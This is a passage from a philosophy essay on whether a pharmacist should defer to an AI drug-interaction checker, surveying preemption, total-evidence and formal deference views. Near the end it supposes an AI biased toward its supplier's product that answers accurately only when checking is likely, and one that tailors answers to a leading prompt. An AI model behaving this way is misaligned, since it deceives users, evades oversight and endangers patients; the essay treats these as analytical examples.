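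Grundmann's *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (Oxford University Press, open access, scheduled for April 2026) develops the view into a general theory. It explains preemptive reasons through higher-order defeat, in which higher-order evidence takes away your justification for a belief. It also replies to the ten most common challenges to preemption and applies the theory to the role of experts in politics and to conspiracy thinking.

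### Treating an AI as an authority

The publisher's description of Grundmann's book doesn't mention AI, and he may not accept that his view applies to systems like the pharmacist's. Grundmann's curriculum vitae (2026) lists a talk called "Against the Epistemic Authority of Generative AI" at a workshop in Bern that March. The title suggests that he opposes extending his view to AI, at least to generative systems. He could do so without contradicting his premises, because an AI can have a better record than its user without having weighed all of the user's evidence.

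Other philosophers are more willing to count AI systems as authorities. Lange follows Rico Hauswald, whose *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) supports the claim that some AI systems could qualify. Hauswald's criterion is being better placed to provide reliable knowledge. Another type of view requires an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate the reasons for its judgements, which would exclude many AI systems and perhaps all of them. Lange points out that AI systems already give advice as experts do, outperform people in some domains, and are often as hard for users to follow as a specialist is for a layperson. But he thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, and that the closest are narrow ones such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

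Lange rejects AI preemptionism, which he defines as the view that when a recognised artificial epistemic authority gives an output in its domain, the user should treat it as a reason that replaces her own independent reasons for or against the claim. He argues that the view is especially tempting because an AI doesn't get tired and can improve much faster than a person. His definition is broader than Grundmann's view, on which the AI's verdict would replace only the pharmacist's domain-specific reasons, meaning those within its area of expertise, and only the ones she can assume it has considered. She could still use what she knows about the AI's record, other pharmacists' views, or logic.

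Grundmann also restricts preemption to laypeople in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, and the pharmacist is an expert. He denies that less capable experts should treat more capable ones as authorities. Experts actively look for new evidence, so they can't assume that someone better has already considered all of theirs. His view therefore applies more clearly to a patient who types the names of two drugs into an AI at home than to the pharmacist. But the pharmacist might be close to a layperson in this respect on a routine question, where she has only looked the pair up in a standard reference.

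### The objections that AI makes stronger

Lange discusses three established objections to preemption and argues that each is more serious when the authority is an AI. One is that preemption encourages uncritical deference. No authority has considered everything, and a less capable person may know something important that the authority has missed. When a system has an excellent record and its workings are hidden, users are likely to assume it has already taken their reasons into account.

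A preemptionist can reply that Grundmann's condition about unshared evidence requires the user to check this assumption. The pharmacist knows what she entered, so she knows that the AI can't have considered a remark the patient made at the counter. If she defers anyway, she has misapplied the view. This is a good reply for facts the AI never received, but a weaker one for facts it received and misread. In the study by Normand and colleagues, the system had both ramipril prescriptions and still flagged a false duplication. The pharmacist can check what she entered much more easily than whether the AI used it properly.

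A preemptionist might add that the system had no authority on that question. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) would support this, since it makes a person's authority on a question depend on how well founded her belief about it is, and not just on her expertise. This would explain why nobody should have deferred to the system about the ramipril. But it doesn't help the pharmacist much, because she would have to know whether the AI's answer was well founded before she could tell whether to defer to it.

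Another objection is that preemption can trap people in bad communities. If you grow up trusting corrupt authorities and aren't allowed to use your own reasons against them, you may never escape. Lange thinks an AI could trap people more thoroughly because it can also shape what they read and lacks the signs that give away an unreliable human expert, such as hesitation or visibly bad reasoning.

Grundmann replies that, with human experts, laypeople can still use social evidence. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg denied that a virus causes AIDS, and laypeople could reject his claim without knowing any virology, because his colleagues had examined and rejected his arguments. Grundmann concedes that this doesn't help where a government has corrupted a whole science, as the Soviet Union did with genetics under Stalin. But he doubts that laypeople there would have discovered the fraud by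 thinking about biology for themselves.

The same reply works for AI as long as people can compare its answers with independent sources. Pharmacists can consult colleagues, reference works and reports of past errors, and Lange overstates how well an AI hides its failures. The system that Normand and colleagues tested often changed its answer when rerun, a warning sign that users can look for without knowing pharmacology. The reply becomes weaker if the colleagues and reference works come to rely on the same AI. It would then matter more that some experts kept using their own reasons. Grundmann's examples support this, since he credits physicists in Nazi Germany with recognising that the official rejection of relativity was a fraud.

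Lange's remaining objection is that preemption cuts people off from their own grounds. A doctor who defers to an AI's diagnosis gives up her medical reasoning, and if the AI returns only a verdict, she has no other reasoning to replace it and doesn't understand why her belief is true. Lackey makes the related point that if you later reject an authority you have relied on completely, you may have no skills left to form your own judgement.

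Grundmann is less worried about losing a single authority, since others are usually available. But he takes seriously the dangers that people who always defer will never understand what they believe, and that a community in which everyone defers will eventually have no experts. His solution is to separate reasoning from believing. A lay mathematician can believe a theorem on an expert's word and still try to prove it "off-line", without basing his belief on the attempt. If he regularly reaches the results he has already accepted on authority, he is gaining understanding and skill.

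The pharmacist could do something similar by writing down her own answer and her reasons before she looks at the AI's. This would preserve her skills if she kept it up, but it takes time, and an employer may not want to pay for reasoning that never changes what she dispenses. If she checks her answers against the AI's, as the mathematician checks his against the expert's, she will also mark herself wrong on the 425 questions in 10,000 that she got right and the AI got wrong. She could discover that she had become more reliable than the AI only by comparing both sets of answers with something else, such as what later happened to the patients.

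## The case for weighing the AI's verdict with your own reasons

On the total evidence view, the pharmacist weighs her own reasons along with the AI's verdict of "safe". She might still follow the AI most of the time, but her reasons could occasionally change what she dispenses.

### Experts as advisers

Lackey argues that we should treat experts as advisers, and her model is the expert witness at a trial. Jurors weigh an expert's testimony with the other evidence, which often includes testimony from an expert called by the other side. There would be little point in having jurors if one expert's testimony replaced everything else they heard.

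An adviser also has to be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines Matilda, an oncologist who is off work when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague reads them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis, but thinks she shouldn't simply assert it to the patient as his doctor, because she couldn't respond if he questioned it. A pharmacist who has only the AI's verdict of "safe" is in much the same position when she hands over the drugs. She therefore has good reason to want more than a one-word verdict, but that reason bears on what she may tell the patient more than on what she should believe, since Matilda should presumably still be confident that her patient has cancer.

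Lackey adds that even when you can't tell which of two experts is more reliable, you can tell which one explains the subject better or is more open-minded. But clear explanation is a poor guide to a language model's reliability. The system that Normand and colleagues tested made its false claims about Monomil XL in the middle of orderly reasoning.

Zagzebski has also supported preemption with experiments on guessing, which Lackey describes. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and people try to predict the next flash. They tend to predict green 75% of the time, which would make them right on about 62.5% of flashes (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats always choose green and are right on 75%. But this result counts only against a bad way of weighing evidence. Someone who weighed it well would realise that green is always the better guess and do as well as the rats.

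In a chapter on epistemic authority for the *Oxford Handbook of Social Epistemology* (2022), Christoph Jäger distinguishes strict critics of preemption, who think it is never appropriate, from moderate ones, who allow it in some circumstances, such as when you have no idea of the answer and know that the authority is highly reliable. He counts himself and Katherine Dormandy as moderates and Lackey as a strict critic, although her 2016 paper, *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, argues that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace our own with them.

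Jäger is mainly concerned with understanding, which he describes as grasping how the parts of a complex whole fit together. He thinks a good authority often helps people see how good their own reasons are. His model is Plato's Socrates, who may not know the answer but can give you new reasons and show you how to rearrange your old ones. A pharmacist would learn more from an AI that showed her why a suspected interaction doesn't matter at this dose than from one that returned only "safe". But she could gain much of this understanding through the "off-line" reasoning that Grundmann recommends, so the argument does not settle what she should believe in the meantime.

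Jäger also doubts that authorities have usually considered all your reasons. He retells a story from the philosopher J. M. Bocheński, who had to plan a long flight as a trainee pilot. After careful calculation, Bocheński decided to pass point A at 9,500 feet and continue to point B. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet was enough and sent him by way of C and D instead, without giving a reason. Bocheński followed the new route, but Jäger asks what would entitle a trainee to assume that the instructor had taken his reasons into account.

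### Whether the AI has already used your evidence

Suppose the AI is well calibrated and gives a probability of 0.9 that the combination is safe for this patient. The pharmacist has a note from the patient's previous hospital, and she thinks she would be four times as likely to find such a note if the combination were dangerous as if it were safe. How confident should she be that the combination is safe?

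If the AI had the note and took proper account of it, she should stay at 0.9, because that figure already reflects the note. The AI's other evidence must have favoured safety by 36 to 1, a probability of about 0.97, and the note reduced this to 9 to 1. If the AI did not have the note, and the note tells her something separate from the evidence the AI did have, she should multiply the AI's odds by the note's likelihood ratio:

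(9/1) × (1/4) = 9/4

Odds of 9 to 4 give a credence of 9/13, or about 0.69.

She can therefore make two opposite mistakes. If the AI has already used the note and she multiplies the odds by 1/4 anyway, she double counts it and ends up at 0.69 instead of 0.9. If the AI never had the note and she stays at 0.9, she neglects evidence that should take her to 0.69. Double counting can also make her too confident of safety. If the note had favoured safety by 4 to 1 and the AI had already used it, counting it again would take her from 0.9 to about 0.97.

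If she thinks there's an even chance that the AI used the note, her credence should be halfway between the two figures, at about 0.80. She could also enter the note and ask the AI for a new assessment, one of the options Lange suggests.

Preemptionists often accuse their critics of double counting. Jäger replies that it is far from clear what the mistake would be. If you have a reason for a belief, and learn that an authority holds the same belief partly for that reason, you have learned a new fact. He finds it hard to see why you couldn't count that fact as well as the reason itself. But different facts can overlap as evidence. If the AI used the note properly in reaching its 0.9, knowing what the note says makes no further difference to the probability. Jäger's point is stronger when the pharmacist isn't sure how good the note is as evidence, because learning that a reliable source relied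 on it would give her more reason to think it relevant.

Dormandy's argument, as Jäger reports it, concerns cases where you and the authority agree. Let *p* be the claim, *a* the fact that the authority believes it, and *r* a reason of your own in its favour. Provided that *a* and *r* are consistent, logically independent and don't make each other less likely, she argues that the two together support *p* better than *a* does alone:

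Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) > Pr(*p* | *a*)

These conditions aren't quite enough. If *a* is the fact that a well-calibrated AI gives a probability of 0.9, and the AI properly used *r* to reach that figure, then *r* adds nothing. But Dormandy's conclusion is often right when the AI returns only a verdict, because it returns "safe" both when the evidence barely favours safety and when the evidence is overwhelming. If the pharmacist knows of a strong reason for safety, the AI's evidence was probably stronger than usual, even if it included that reason. So she can become somewhat more confident without double counting, although she shouldn't add the reason at full strength.

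The pharmacist's confidence in the AI's answers has to average 0.95, so if her agreement with an answer raises her confidence in it, her disagreement has to lower it. Someone who accepts the argument above therefore can't give no weight to reasons against the authority on the grounds that the authority must have considered and rejected them.

### Lange's four grounds for withholding deference

Lange defines his view in terms of combining reasons, and then turns the definition into a procedure. The user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, on any of four grounds:

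1. Domain mismatch. The question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved reliable. For example, the AI's developers may have tested it only on adults, and the patient is a newborn.
2. Signs of unreliability. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a habit of flagging false duplications.
3. A conflicting authority. A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
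4. Novel evidence. The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider, like the hospital note.

His procedure ends with the words "Otherwise, U defers to AEA", where U is the user and AEA the artificial epistemic authority. The pharmacist's own disagreement is not one of the four grounds, and she is not accurate enough to count as an authority of comparable reliability. If none of the grounds applies, it seems she should defer, however strong her pharmacological reasons appear to her.

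Lange starts from weighing and arrives at a rule that looks very much like preemption with exceptions. Lackey has made the reverse complaint about Raz and Zagzebski, who allow you to stop treating someone as an authority when you have reason to doubt what they tell you. She thinks "follow the authority, except when you have strong evidence against its authority" is just what people who weigh evidence would recommend.

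Whether Lange's view is conditional preemption depends on what "defers" means. If the pharmacist adopts the AI's credence when no exception applies, the reasons she shares with the AI have no weight, as on Grundmann's view. If she gives the AI's answer a great deal of weight and her own reasons a little, her credence will usually differ slightly from the AI's, and she hasn't fully deferred. Lange's text supports both readings, since he writes that users should "strongly defer" by default, but also that the AI's output should not wholly replace their reasoning. But when he explains "partial aggregation", he lets the user bring back only reasons that the AI might not have considered, which a preemptionist could accept. So his procedure amounts to conditional preemption, even though his definition doesn't.

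The definition and the procedure lead to different conclusions about the ramipril error. The system had both prescriptions and was working within its domain. Suppose it had no record of similar errors and no other authority had looked at the case. Then none of the four grounds would apply, so under the procedure the pharmacist should defer and stop the smaller tablet. Under the definition, she could weigh the fact that the two tablets make up the intended dose, and that fact would surely outweigh the AI's recommendation.

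Lange could add a fifth ground covering apparent mistakes in how the AI has used shared evidence. But anyone who disagrees with the AI could usually claim to have found such a mistake, so he would need to limit this ground, for example by requiring that the mistakes the user thinks she has found usually turn out to be real.

Lange's procedure is closer to Grundmann's view than the labels suggest:

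| Situation | Lange | Grundmann |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the source's domain | Withhold deference | No preemption |
| The source has a record of bias or error | Withhold or revisit deference | The record is evidence about whether the source is an expert |
| Another authority disagrees | Withhold or revisit deference | The disagreement counts as social evidence |
| You have evidence that the source lacks | Ask again with the evidence, or weigh it yourself | Weigh that evidence, but not evidence the source has considered |
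| The evidence permits several rational answers | No separate ground | No preemption |
| The source seems to have misused shared evidence | No separate ground, unless the errors recur | Your own reading of that evidence doesn't count |

Grundmann and Lange still disagree about what a user should presume. Grundmann thinks a layperson rarely has evidence that a human expert lacks, so the layperson can normally presume that the expert has considered whatever the layperson knows. Lange thinks users are too ready to presume this about an AI. He seems right about systems like the pharmacist's. A human specialist who examines a patient can discover things that nobody has written down, but the AI has only its training and whatever the pharmacist or the record supplies.

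Grundmann also disagrees with Lange and Lackey about shared evidence, at least if Lange's definition takes priority over his procedure. Grundmann thinks the pharmacist's own reading of evidence the AI has considered should have no weight, while Lange and Lackey think it should have some. The worked example supports Grundmann if the AI has used the evidence well and gives a calibrated probability. It supports Lange and Lackey if the AI may have misread the evidence or gives only a verdict.

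The dispute is also partly about where an expert's domain ends. As Jäger reports, Constantin and Grundmann consider an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible on a certain night, and a layperson who looks up at a clear sky and can't see it. They agree that the layperson may use what she sees, but they say the question is now outside the astronomer's domain, because the layperson's method is at least as good as the astronomer's. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would also lose her authority if the layperson looked up and did see the comet. This doesn't change what the layperson should believe, but it suggests that preemptionists can treat almost any good use of one's own reasons as an exception by defining the domain more narrowly.

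Lange claims that his view has practical advantages. It would help professionals keep their skills, because they have to stay alert for the four grounds. It would also add an epistemic reason for human oversight of AI to the usual moral ones, such as accountability and autonomy, because someone has to notice when one of the grounds applies. But someone also has to check Grundmann's conditions, so his view would share these advantages. How much either kind of oversight improves decisions depends on how well people can tell when an exception applies.

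If we reject preemption, we don't have to replace our own evidence with an authority's testimony, but we still have to decide how much the authority's opinion should bind us. Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what positive duties we might then have towards people who know better. Formal work on deference gives some more precise answers.

### Formal principles of deference

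The simplest formal principle is to adopt whatever credence the expert has. If *P*(*q*) is the expert's credence in a claim *q*, and π stands for your own credences, then

π(*q* | *P*(*q*) = *x*) = *x*

So if the pharmacist learns only that the AI gives 0.9, her credence should be 0.9. In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues call principles of this type "Reflection" and include Haim Gaifman's 1988 work on expert functions in the family.

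Ned Hall (2004) distinguished between an expert who has more data than you and one who is better at assessing data. If the AI has all the pharmacist's data and more, she can adopt its credence. If it is better at assessing data but lacks the hospital note, she should want the credence it would have after taking the note into account. Multiplying the AI's odds by 1/4 only approximates this, because the 4 to 1 is her own assessment of the note. If a better assessor would put the note at 2 to 1, the odds should be 9 to 2 and her credence about 0.82, not 0.69. She would therefore do better to give the AI the note than to adjust the odds herself.

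You can't follow Reflection while leaving open that the expert might be "modest", which means being less than certain that its own opinions are the ones to follow. Dorst and colleagues give an example with two possible situations, *a* and *b*. In *a*, the expert is 70% confident that the situation is *a*, and in *b* it is only 40% confident of this. Suppose you learn that the expert is 70% confident. This can only happen in *a*, so you should be certain that the situation is *a*. But Reflection requires you to be only 70% confident.

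A common repair, called New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that its opinions are the expert ones. In the example, an expert that learned this would become certain of *a*, and so would you. Dorst and colleagues accept this principle but show that it is too weak, because it also permits deference to a source that is reliably wrong. Suppose that in each of two possible situations, the supposed expert is 80% confident that the other is the real one. If it learned which opinion was the expert one, it would know which situation it was in and correct itself. New Reflection is therefore satisfied, even though the supposed expert's actual opinions are less accurate than a coin toss.

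They propose instead that you defer to an expert when you would prefer to make any decision using the expert's opinions rather than your own, and compare this to giving someone power of attorney. They prove that this kind of deference is equivalent to a principle called Total Trust, and also to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on any reasonable measure. *Local Trust*, a blog post based on the paper, explains that under Total Trust, if you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at or above a threshold, your own estimate should be too. An expert can meet this standard even if it is unsure of its own accuracy.

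The standard also applies to an expert you trust on only one topic. In *Local Trust*, Alice forecasts rain with 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% confidence, and your own probability of rain is 40%. If you learn that she is at least 75% confident, your probability rises to 75%. If you learn that she is exactly 75% confident, it rises only to 70%, because she is a little overconfident at that level. These figures are consistent if it always rains when she is 100% confident, and if one in six of her forecasts of 75% or higher is a 100% forecast, since (1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 0.7) = 0.75.

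Letting Alice decide whether to take bets on rain is still better than deciding from your own 40%. If a bet is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 72%, Alice will take it when she is 75% confident, which is a slight mistake because the true chance is 70%. She will also take it when she is 100% confident. It rains on 75% of all the bets she takes, so taking them all is better than turning them all down, as you would. It would be better still to hear her forecast and then use your adjusted figure of 70% or 100%.

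This helps the total evidence view. The pharmacist can prefer the AI's judgement to her own unaided judgement on every question about drug interactions and still gain something by combining the two. Jäger makes a related point, citing unpublished work with Shackel. If you treat an authority's credence as evidence and update on it by Bayes' rule, your credence will not in general match the authority's, because it also depends on what you believed beforehand and how trustworthy you took the authority to be.

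Expected accuracy can also define who counts as an authority. Under Bokros's (2021) definition, which Jäger quotes, someone is an authority for you on a claim if you judge that their expected accuracy on it is higher than yours would be without following them. Lange cites Bokros's model as support for total evidence views. Since the definition applies claim by claim, an AI could be the pharmacist's authority on a common drug combination but not on a rare one. The definition also counts a source as an authority even if it is only very slightly more accurate than you. Jäger would require a larger gap, and thinks someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

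A very capable source can still fail the test that Dorst and colleagues propose. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, ChatGPT overestimated its chances of success. Anyone who knew by how much should not use its estimates to decide which conjectures are worth paying for it to attempt.

The benefit of combining also depends on how well the pharmacist judges her own evidence. She lowers the AI's 0.9 to 0.69 because of a note it lacked, which by her own estimate is an improvement. But if such notes turn up just as often with safe combinations as with dangerous ones, the right likelihood ratio is 1, and she would have done better to keep the 0.9.

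## Whether an AI is a party to a disagreement or a measuring instrument

All of these theories began as accounts of how to respond to other people, so the pharmacist might doubt that they apply to software. When her blood-pressure monitor gives a figure she didn't expect, she wouldn't call it a disagreement. She checks the cuff, takes another reading and allows for the monitor's usual error. If the AI is also an instrument, nobody has contradicted her, and its answer of "safe" is a reading for her to interpret.

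### The case against calling an accurate AI an expert

According to one common argument for trusting AI, if patients may trust a cardiologist whose reasoning they can't follow, users may trust an AI whose computations they can't follow. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, criticises arguments of this kind and disputes that some shared opacity makes experts and AI systems "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust.

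Perhaps the strongest support for her position is that the cardiologist is opaque only to some people. Other cardiologists taught and examined her and can question her decisions, so the patient relies on their scrutiny as well as on her. The developers of a large language model usually can't work out from its billions of parameters why it returned "safe" for a particular prescription. They can test how often it is right, which the pharmacist would also want to know about a monitor.

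In the abstract of a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau also objects to presenting these systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses. If an AI doesn't diagnose anything, it can't reach a different diagnosis from the doctor's. "The AI disagrees with me" would then be a figure of speech, like saying that two bathroom scales disagree.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject other philosophers' claim that people are obliged to rely on an AI's predictions when it is accurate enough. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities of the person who has it, and argue that an expert needs understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have. For example, a pharmacist who knows that one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down another can predict trouble with a new drug that depends on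 the same enzyme. A system that had learned only which pairs are labeled "dangerous" might match her on every familiar pair and fail on the new one.

Understanding is therefore some evidence of reliability beyond the tested cases. Within the tested range, though, whether the AI understands pharmacology makes no difference to what the pharmacist should believe, because she calculated 0.77 from two error rates alone. If an expert has to understand the subject, the AI isn't one, but she can still have good reason to accept its answer.

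Ferrario and his co-authors still allow AI a part in authority. They use the theory of distributed cognition, on which a single process of thinking can extend over several people and tools. If a person makes an AI system part of her own thinking in the right way, they argue, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority, and others should decide whether to trust that hybrid. This fits the patient's position well, since he deals with a pharmacist who uses an AI and not with the AI itself. It helps the pharmacist less, because she and the AI disagree about whether the drug combination is "safe" or "dangerous", and she still needs a rule for choosing. The hybrid also does no better than the AI alone unless she contributes more than her verdict, such as the hospital note.

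### Whether an AI could be both

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau has misjudged the purpose of the analogy. In their view, it is meant to show that an AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that an AI is an expert, and they argue that her objections to this conclusion fail. They also regard AI as a new kind of case in which being a scientific instrument doesn't rule out being an expert.

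The pharmacist's AI supports them on this last point. She can measure its error rate on a thousand questions with known answers, as she would with an instrument, though few colleagues would agree to such a test. She can also ask it why it gave an answer and get a paragraph about enzymes, which she couldn't get from a monitor.

An AI's resemblance to both a monitor and a colleague doesn't mean she can trust it for the reasons she trusts them. The philosopher Duede agrees that today's AI has features of both instruments and experts, but argues that people have different reasons for believing each to be reliable, and that neither kind of reason is enough for deep learning. The reasons for trusting a monitor include a physical account of how it works, while those for trusting a colleague might include her training and her standing among other pharmacists. An AI that passes a licensing exam has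 met one test for colleagues, but the exam's designers assumed a human candidate, who wouldn't usually answer hard questions about kidney failure correctly and then misread two tablet strengths.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests leaving the classification open. Most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, which he presumes current systems lack. Some philosophers have responded by revising the concepts, and Bell cites Hauswald's account of artificial epistemic authorities as an example. He thinks such revisions do little to settle when to rely on an AI. He would model the AI as a human testifier for a particular question, then check whether the similarities that matter to that question hold. So the pharmacist could treat the AI as a well-read colleague when she estimates how often it knows about a drug interaction, but drop the comparison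 when she asks whether it would admit to being unsure.

### Instruments that learn

The instrument view has its own difficulty, because an AI is an unusual instrument. According to Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, traditional accounts of measurement assume that an instrument converts what it detects into a value by a fixed rule with a physical justification. They also assume that its errors are stable enough for users to describe and reduce, and that scientists interpret the value afterwards, as a separate step. A blood-pressure monitor roughly fits this description. If it reads 5 units higher than a reference device, the pharmacist can subtract 5 from its readings.

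A machine-learning system gets its rule from training data instead, often without any physical model of what it measures. Žliobaitė points out that the choice of data and training method then becomes part of the measurement, and that two systems can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. Users often have no access to the data and know little about where the system fails. Explaining a single output doesn't fully solve this, because knowing which features led to it may not establish that it is a valid measurement.

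The pharmacist can't correct for the AI's 5% error rate by subtracting something from its answers, since each answer is either right or wrong, and the wrong ones may cluster where the training data were thin. It may also be unclear what the AI measures. Suppose its developers trained it on past prescriptions and treated each pharmacist's decision as the right answer. An answer of "safe" would then mean that the AI predicts pharmacists would approve the combination. Combinations that pharmacists approve are usually safe, but if pharmacists tend to miss the same danger, the AI would miss it too, and a test scored against other pharmacists' decisions wouldn't reveal the problem.

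Žliobaitė thinks that such systems blur the line between instruments and agents because they do some of the inference scientists used to do, though she doesn't attribute intentions or understanding to them. Her account makes the instrument view more demanding. In *Instrumental Perspectivism*, Mitchell (2019) asks whether machine learning could meet the norms that scientists apply to nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a technique for determining molecular structure. A pharmacist who calls her AI an instrument should presumably ask a similar question about it, which a single accuracy figure won't answer.

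### Treating both parties as thermometers

If the AI is a gauge, the pharmacist could regard herself as one too. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, says that he treats you as a thermometer when he uses your beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. He asks whether he should treat himself the same way, comparing his belief with yours as a third person would compare the readings of two thermometers. If he should, it appears that he can't reasonably trust his own convictions over yours unless he already had reason to think himself more likely to be right. White uses probabilistic considerations to suggest that the situation might not be as bad as it seems.

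In the pharmacist's case, a third person who sees one gauge with a 95% record reading "safe" and another with an 85% record reading "dangerous" will give "safe" a credence of 0.77, the same as under Elga's rule. Calling the AI an instrument is therefore no reason to give its answer less weight. It may seem to be a reason if the pharmacist calls only the AI an instrument and still treats her own conclusion as something she can simply see to be true.

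Some philosophers object that the pharmacist can't treat her own belief as a reading. Enoch argues that she has to rely on her own judgement even to read the gauges. Another objection is that learning what she believes tells her nothing new. Lasonen-Aarnio replies in a talk that people don't have perfect access to their own states of mind, and that evidence about those states is less inert than many think. The instrument view may still have limits. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that treating our reasoning capacities like any other instrument can't coherently explain why we should lose confidence when we are uncertain about what rationality itself requires. The pharmacist can mostly avoid that problem, since her doubt is about whether two drugs interact and how often she gets such questions right.

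Treating both parties as gauges also doesn't mean giving equally accurate ones equal weight every time. Roush (2009), in *Second guessing*, reaches this conclusion from a general framework for self-doubt, and argues that rationality alone, without further substantive information, can't settle what to do when a peer disagrees. A simple example shows one kind of information that matters. Imagine two pharmacists who are each right 85% of the time, with safe and dangerous combinations equally common. One is cautious and gets 95% of dangerous combinations right but only 75% of safe ones. The other gets 85% of each. If their errors are independent and the cautious one says "dangerous" while the other says "safe", the probability of danger is

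(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85) = 0.1425 / 0.355 ≈ 0.40

When the verdicts are reversed, the cautious pharmacist is right about 73% of the time. Each pharmacist is right in half of all their disagreements, as the equal weight view would predict, but anyone who knows which of them said "dangerous" can pick the right one more than half the time.

The system that Normand and colleagues tested also erred toward false alarms, raising some but missing no patient with a problem. A pharmacist using it should give more weight to an all-clear than to a warning, at least for patients like those in the study.

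### What the pharmacist can do under each stance

If she treats the AI as an instrument, she does most of the work before any disagreement. She tests it on questions whose answers she can check, and records its errors separately for safe and dangerous combinations and for common and rare ones. When it gives a surprising answer, she checks for a fault in that reading. Someone may have entered the dose in the wrong units, or the supplier may have replaced the model since she tested it. If she finds no fault, she treats "safe" as a reading with a margin of error, which for a yes/no answer is the probability that it is wrong. She combines that probability with her own verdict as before.

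If a colleague disagreed with her, she would probably start by asking for his reasons. He might mention a fact she didn't know, such as a trial in which patients took both drugs without harm, and she could look the trial up. That would give her new evidence about the drugs, as well as a better estimate of how reliable he is. She can ask an AI for reasons too, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer.

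A colleague may also know something about her. Suppose he has noticed that on this class of drugs she is right only 60% of the time. If a source that is right 95% of the time now contradicts her on one of these drugs, the probability that it is right is

(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60) ≈ 0.93

instead of 0.77. An AI with access to her past answers could supply the same figure. This doesn't make it a colleague, however, since a breathalyser also provides a driver with evidence about his own judgement.

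The remaining difference is that a colleague can answer for a mistake. Inkeri Koskinen argues that the trust scientists depend on is possible only between agents who can take responsibility for what they do. In her view, AI applications can't take responsibility, so scientists can only rely on them, and they do so blindly because the applications are opaque. *Of Opaque Oracles* presents AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, as an opaque system that scientists can rely on without this kind of trust. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters replies that developers can be epistemically responsible for systems whose workings they can't follow. Robertson (2025) goes further in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, arguing that people may appropriately trust an AI that nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so.

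Responsibility matters a great deal to a harmed patient who wants someone to explain what happened, but it matters less in judging whether the combination is safe. If a colleague takes more care because he could lose his licence, that care already shows in his track record, and the pharmacist shouldn't count it again.

### Whether the stance changes the credence

Suppose the pharmacist types her questions into a terminal without knowing whether a program or a team of pharmacologists answers them. She has a complete record of the answerer's errors, including how they vary with the question and how far they overlap with her own. If she then learns that the answerer is a program, Bayes' rule gives her no reason to change her credence in "safe", because the answer has the same likelihood ratio whether it came from a program or a team. Kelly's comparison of a peer with a rain-forecasting device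 supports this conclusion.

In practice her record is never complete, and what she knows about the source helps her fill the gaps. She would expect a human team to make more mistakes at the end of a night shift, and a program to make more with a badly scanned form. Treating the source as a party or as an instrument can therefore change her credence by changing what she expects in cases she hasn't tested.

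One kind gives answers that depend on how the question is worded. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time when the wording is neutral, but a technician has typed "These two are fine together, aren't they?" The AI then answers "safe" for 99% of safe combinations and also for 30% of dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio of "safe" falls from 19 to 3.3, and after the pharmacist includes her own verdict of "dangerous", her credence in "safe" is about 0.37. If the pharmacist had instead typed "I think this is dangerous", the AI might answer "safe" for 80% of safe combinations and only 1% of dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio of "safe" would then be 80, and her credence would be about 0.93. So the same answer could justify either dispensing the drugs or withholding them, depending on how the prompt was worded.

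Instruments also have conditions of use, as someone who favours the instrument view can point out. A thermometer in direct sunlight, for example, reads too high. In principle the pharmacist could measure a separate error rate for each wording, but there are far too many wordings to test, and her own opinion is one of the things that varies. Thinking of the AI as a witness may remind her to check what it received from her or the technician, because people already know that a leading question spoils a witness's answer, whereas they have no such habit when reading a gauge.

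The other kind is a system with aims of its own. *Should one trust experts?* makes rational deference depend on how competent the expert and the layperson each are, and on how far their interests match. A thermometer has no interests, and the instrument view treats an interest that distorts an adviser's answers as one more source of error. That is accurate, but it leaves out where the errors will be. Unlike an incompetent adviser's mistakes, a corrupt adviser's depend on who profits from them.

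Suppose the aim belongs to a drug company that supplies the AI. The AI is right 95% of the time on other firms' products. On combinations that include the company's own product, which make up 2% of the questions, it returns "safe" for every safe combination and for 60% of the dangerous ones. Its overall accuracy is still 94.5%, so an ordinary test would hardly detect the difference. But if the pharmacist thinks a combination with that product is dangerous and the AI returns "safe", her credence in "safe" should be about 0.23 instead of 0.77.

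She could find this out by testing the system separately on questions about the company's product, as she might test a thermometer at low temperatures. That stops working if the system's answers also depend on whether anyone is likely to check them. Its record would then come from questions it had reason to answer accurately. If another system had the same record but answered the same way whether or not anyone was likely to check, the two could deserve very different credences on a question that nobody will check.

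## When you know something the AI does not

If the patient mentions a herbal remedy that isn't in his record, the pharmacist has evidence that the AI lacked when it returned "safe". The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book that compared clinicians' judgement with simple formulas. A formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but you know he has just broken his leg. You should predict that he will stay at home, even if the formula is usually much more accurate than you.

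### The broken leg

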